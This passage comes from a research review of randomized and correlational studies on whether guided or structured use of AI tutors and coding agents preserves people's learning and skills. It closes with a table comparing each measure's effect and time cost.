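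Chou and colleagues randomly assigned 16 programmers to use an agent with or without the graph, eight in each group. Everyone completed three 15-minute tasks, each building on the last, in a program that turns marked-up text into web pages. They then spent about 20 minutes answering questions about the program. While answering, they couldn't give the agent new instructions, but they could still look at the program and, if they had it, the graph.

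On questions about features they had asked the agent to build, the graph group scored a median of 6.0 out of 16 points and the other group 5.5. Cliff's delta was 0.03 (95% range −0.49 to 0.53). This is the chance that a random member of the graph group outscores a random member of the other group, minus the chance of the reverse. The range is wide enough that the study could have missed a large benefit or a large harm.

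The graph may have changed what people learned. Across the whole test, graph users scored a median of 7.5 out of 18 on how parts of the program fit together, compared with 4.0 for the others. They scored lower on finding exact places in the code (0.5 against 2.0 out of 5). Both differences could be due to chance. The graph also displays the connections between parts, so some of the points for how parts fit together may reflect an ability to read the graph rather than a mental model of the program.

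Using the graph didn't clearly take extra time. People without it took a median of 4.5 minutes longer on the later tasks than on the first, while the graph users barely slowed down. This is the study's clearest difference, but Chou and colleagues didn't plan the comparison in advance. Even with the graph, all eight users admitted accepting at least some changes without really checking them.

The experiment had no group working without an agent, so it can't show whether the graph prevents a loss of understanding. It also didn't test people after taking the tool away.

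### Telling people how to use AI

Some low-cost measures advise people on how to use AI without changing the tool. *Guidance Over Adoption* (Gallegos, 2026) tested this in an econometrics course at a Chilean university, where students could use an assistant built from the course materials. Before the final exam, a random half of the 289 students in the analysis got three emails. The emails encouraged them to have the assistant tutor them step by step, suggested prompts for getting practice questions and feedback, and urged them to check its answers.

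Those students scored 0.21 standard deviations higher on the final exam, which they took on paper, and were 12 percentage points more likely to pass it. They did better on questions that required written reasoning, but not on multiple-choice questions. An earlier set of emails, which only encouraged students to use the assistant, hadn't improved their midterm results.

The emails raised the share of students who used the assistant like a tutor by only about 10 percentage points. If the whole gain came from that tenth of the class, those students would have had to improve by about two standard deviations on average, which is implausible. The emails probably also helped in other ways, perhaps by getting students to do more practice questions, or chance may have exaggerated the gain.

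Contractor and Reyes found six experiments, including the Turkish and Chilean ones, that randomly steered learners towards a particular way of using the same AI. Test scores rose in four of them, by 0.18 standard deviations for the Turkish tutor compared with the chatbot, 0.13 to 0.14 for required note-taking, 0.22 for the Chilean emails (slightly more than Gallegos reports) and 0.78 for a fixed sequence of prompts. *The Role of Instructional Guidance in Generative AI-Assisted Learning*, a 2026 study, used a similar sequence to have construction engineering students review a lesson in five steps, working with an AI to clarify, organize and connect the material.

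In one of the other two experiments, students learned no more from a more structured tutor than from ChatGPT. In the other, written guidance led students to paste in fewer questions but didn't raise their exam scores. These figures mostly compare guided AI with unguided AI. The Turkish tutor's 0.18 only offset the loss caused by the chatbot.

Maier and colleagues' short messages to people about their own use of an assistant are also among the few measures found to help in randomized experiments that tested people without AI.

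AI companies have built similar guidance into their products. ChatGPT's study mode takes students through a problem step by step and checks their understanding. OpenAI's *New tools for understanding AI and learning outcomes* (2026) reports a trial in which more than 300 college students prepared for two exams using either study mode or ordinary online resources without AI. Students with study mode scored about 15% higher in microeconomics. There was no clear difference in neuroscience, where technical problems cut into some students' study time. The trial had no group using ordinary ChatGPT, so it can't show whether study mode's guidance helped.

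Restrictions may not always be necessary. 190researchblog's *How Unrestricted AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning* describes an experiment in which 334 students prepared for an economics exam with either a textbook alone or one of two kinds of access to a GPT-4 tutor. It reports that unrestricted access improved learning. Guidance on using AI doesn't guarantee a gain. Gizmodo's *This Professor Let Half His Class Use AI. Here's What Happened* reports on a course in which one section could use AI with guidance and another got similar guidance without AI. The section with AI was more engaged and confident but did no better on paper exams. With only two sections, other differences between them could have hidden an effect.

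The order of practice problems can also matter. Knowledge at Wharton's *How Personalized AI Tutors Can Help Students Learn* describes a five-month Python course in ten Taipei high schools, where an algorithm adjusted the difficulty of problems for a random half of the students. Those students scored 0.15 standard deviations higher on exams than students who got the problems in a fixed order, with no extra teaching time. Both groups had an AI tutor, so the study doesn't show whether students would have learned more without one.

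### Regular work without AI

Setting aside time to work without AI is an obvious way to make up for lost practice. Tatel found that even occasional use of a skill slowed the loss of accuracy in skills that involve movement. *Epistemological Debt* (2026) proposes that programmers work out and defend a change without AI before they may use AI on that part of a program. According to the paper, nobody has validated this proposal.

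The colonoscopy studies offer mixed, indirect evidence. Doctors in both Poland and Japan did some of their examinations without AI, but unassisted detection fell only in Poland. Neither study compared this mixed use with constant use of AI, so the Polish doctors might have done even worse if they had always used AI.

Simulators could provide practice when ordinary work doesn't. In *Micro-Randomized Trial of an AI-Simulated Practice Tool for Therapeutic Skills* (2026), students practised therapy skills with an AI simulation over five weeks, reviewing each session in a randomly chosen way. They rated practice most useful when they got AI feedback and reflected on particular things they had said, about 1.3 points higher on a seven-point scale than when they reflected on the whole session without feedback. But the trial measured students' opinions, not their skill, and every student used the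 simulator. Such opinions can be unreliable, as the Turkish pupils wrongly believed that the tutor had improved their exam results.

### Advice that rests on correlation

Programmers are often told to ask an AI questions instead of requesting code. The patterns of use that Shen and Tamkin found fit that advice, but their participants chose how to use the assistant. The same problem affects Sankaranarayanan's finding that, among people who used AI freely, the six who repaired the fault had asked for an average of 4.2 explanations, compared with 0.4 among the 20 who failed. Asking may have helped the six understand more, or they may have asked because they already knew enough to be curious.

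Advice to review changes carefully has equally weak support, since it rests on the seven careful reviewers in Balepur and colleagues' study.

Some evidence also suggests that working more slowly with AI preserves skill. Contractor and Reyes cite a study of Chinese secondary students in which AI lowered exam scores mainly among those who finished their homework fastest. AI users who spent as long on their homework as students without AI scored the same on exams. Slowing down the fast finishers might help them, but they may also have been the students who cared least about the homework.

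Because students didn't all follow the study's plan, *Beyond Access* (2026) grouped them by how they had actually used a language model, which made its comparison correlational. Statistics students who used the model in a guided way scored about 14 points higher on the final exam than those who used it freely or not at all, but the gap could be due to chance. Even if the gap is real, it might only reflect that conscientious students are more likely to follow guidance.

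Doing well with AI's help is a poor sign that someone is using it in a way that preserves skill. In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026), people played a board game with an AI's help and then without it. Those who did better with help tended to do worse alone (a correlation of −0.31). The group that had used AI showed no reliable advantage in the unassisted rounds.

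### The price of slowing down

Each comparison in this table involved random assignment.

| Measure | Compared with | Later test | Result | Cost in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tutor that gives hints (Bastani and colleagues) | Plain chatbot; books and notes | Exam without AI, same session | 0.18 standard deviations better than the chatbot; about the same as books | 13% more time with the tool than with the chatbot |
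| Explaining code first (Sankaranarayanan) | Unrestricted AI; working by hand | Repair without AI, straight afterwards | 62% succeeded, against 23% and 69% | 16 minutes more than unrestricted AI |
| Graph of the program (Chou and colleagues) | Same agent without the graph | Questions with the interface still open | About equal | None clear |
| Emails on tutor-style use (Gallegos) | Same assistant without the emails | Final exam on paper | 0.21 standard deviations better | Three emails to read |
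| Messages about one's own AI use (Maier and colleagues) | Same assistant without the messages | Test without AI, straight afterwards | 65.5% correct, against 60% | A short message after each problem |
| Study mode (OpenAI) | Online resources without AI | Two exams | About 15% better in one, unclear in the other | Sessions of about 40 minutes, though use varied |

The tutor and the explanation gate worked in settings where people couldn't avoid them. The Turkish pupils couldn't open other websites, and Sankaranarayanan's software undid any attempt to bypass the gate. At home, a pupil who wants the answer can open an ordinary chatbot, and a programmer can ask another AI to write the explanation. Even in the gate experiment, 62% of the rejected explanations just repeated the prompt or the names in the code.

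Nobody seems to have measured how many people keep using these safeguards once they are free to stop, but there are signs that people might stop. Of the people who used the gate, 72% at first called it annoying or an obstacle, although 64% of those who repaired the fault said they knew where to look only because of it. The chatbot users in Balepur and colleagues' study wanted an agent next time, and some developers in METR's study refused to work without AI.

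People may accept a slower method more readily if they need it only for the work that matters most. In Sankaranarayanan's experiment, the gate took roughly two minutes for each block of code. At that rate, a programmer who accepts 30 blocks a day would spend about an hour explaining them. The online shop could instead require explanations only for code that handles payments. For five such blocks a day, that would take about ten minutes. The programmer would then have had to explain how the discount, points and currency conversion fitted together before the first wrong total appeared.
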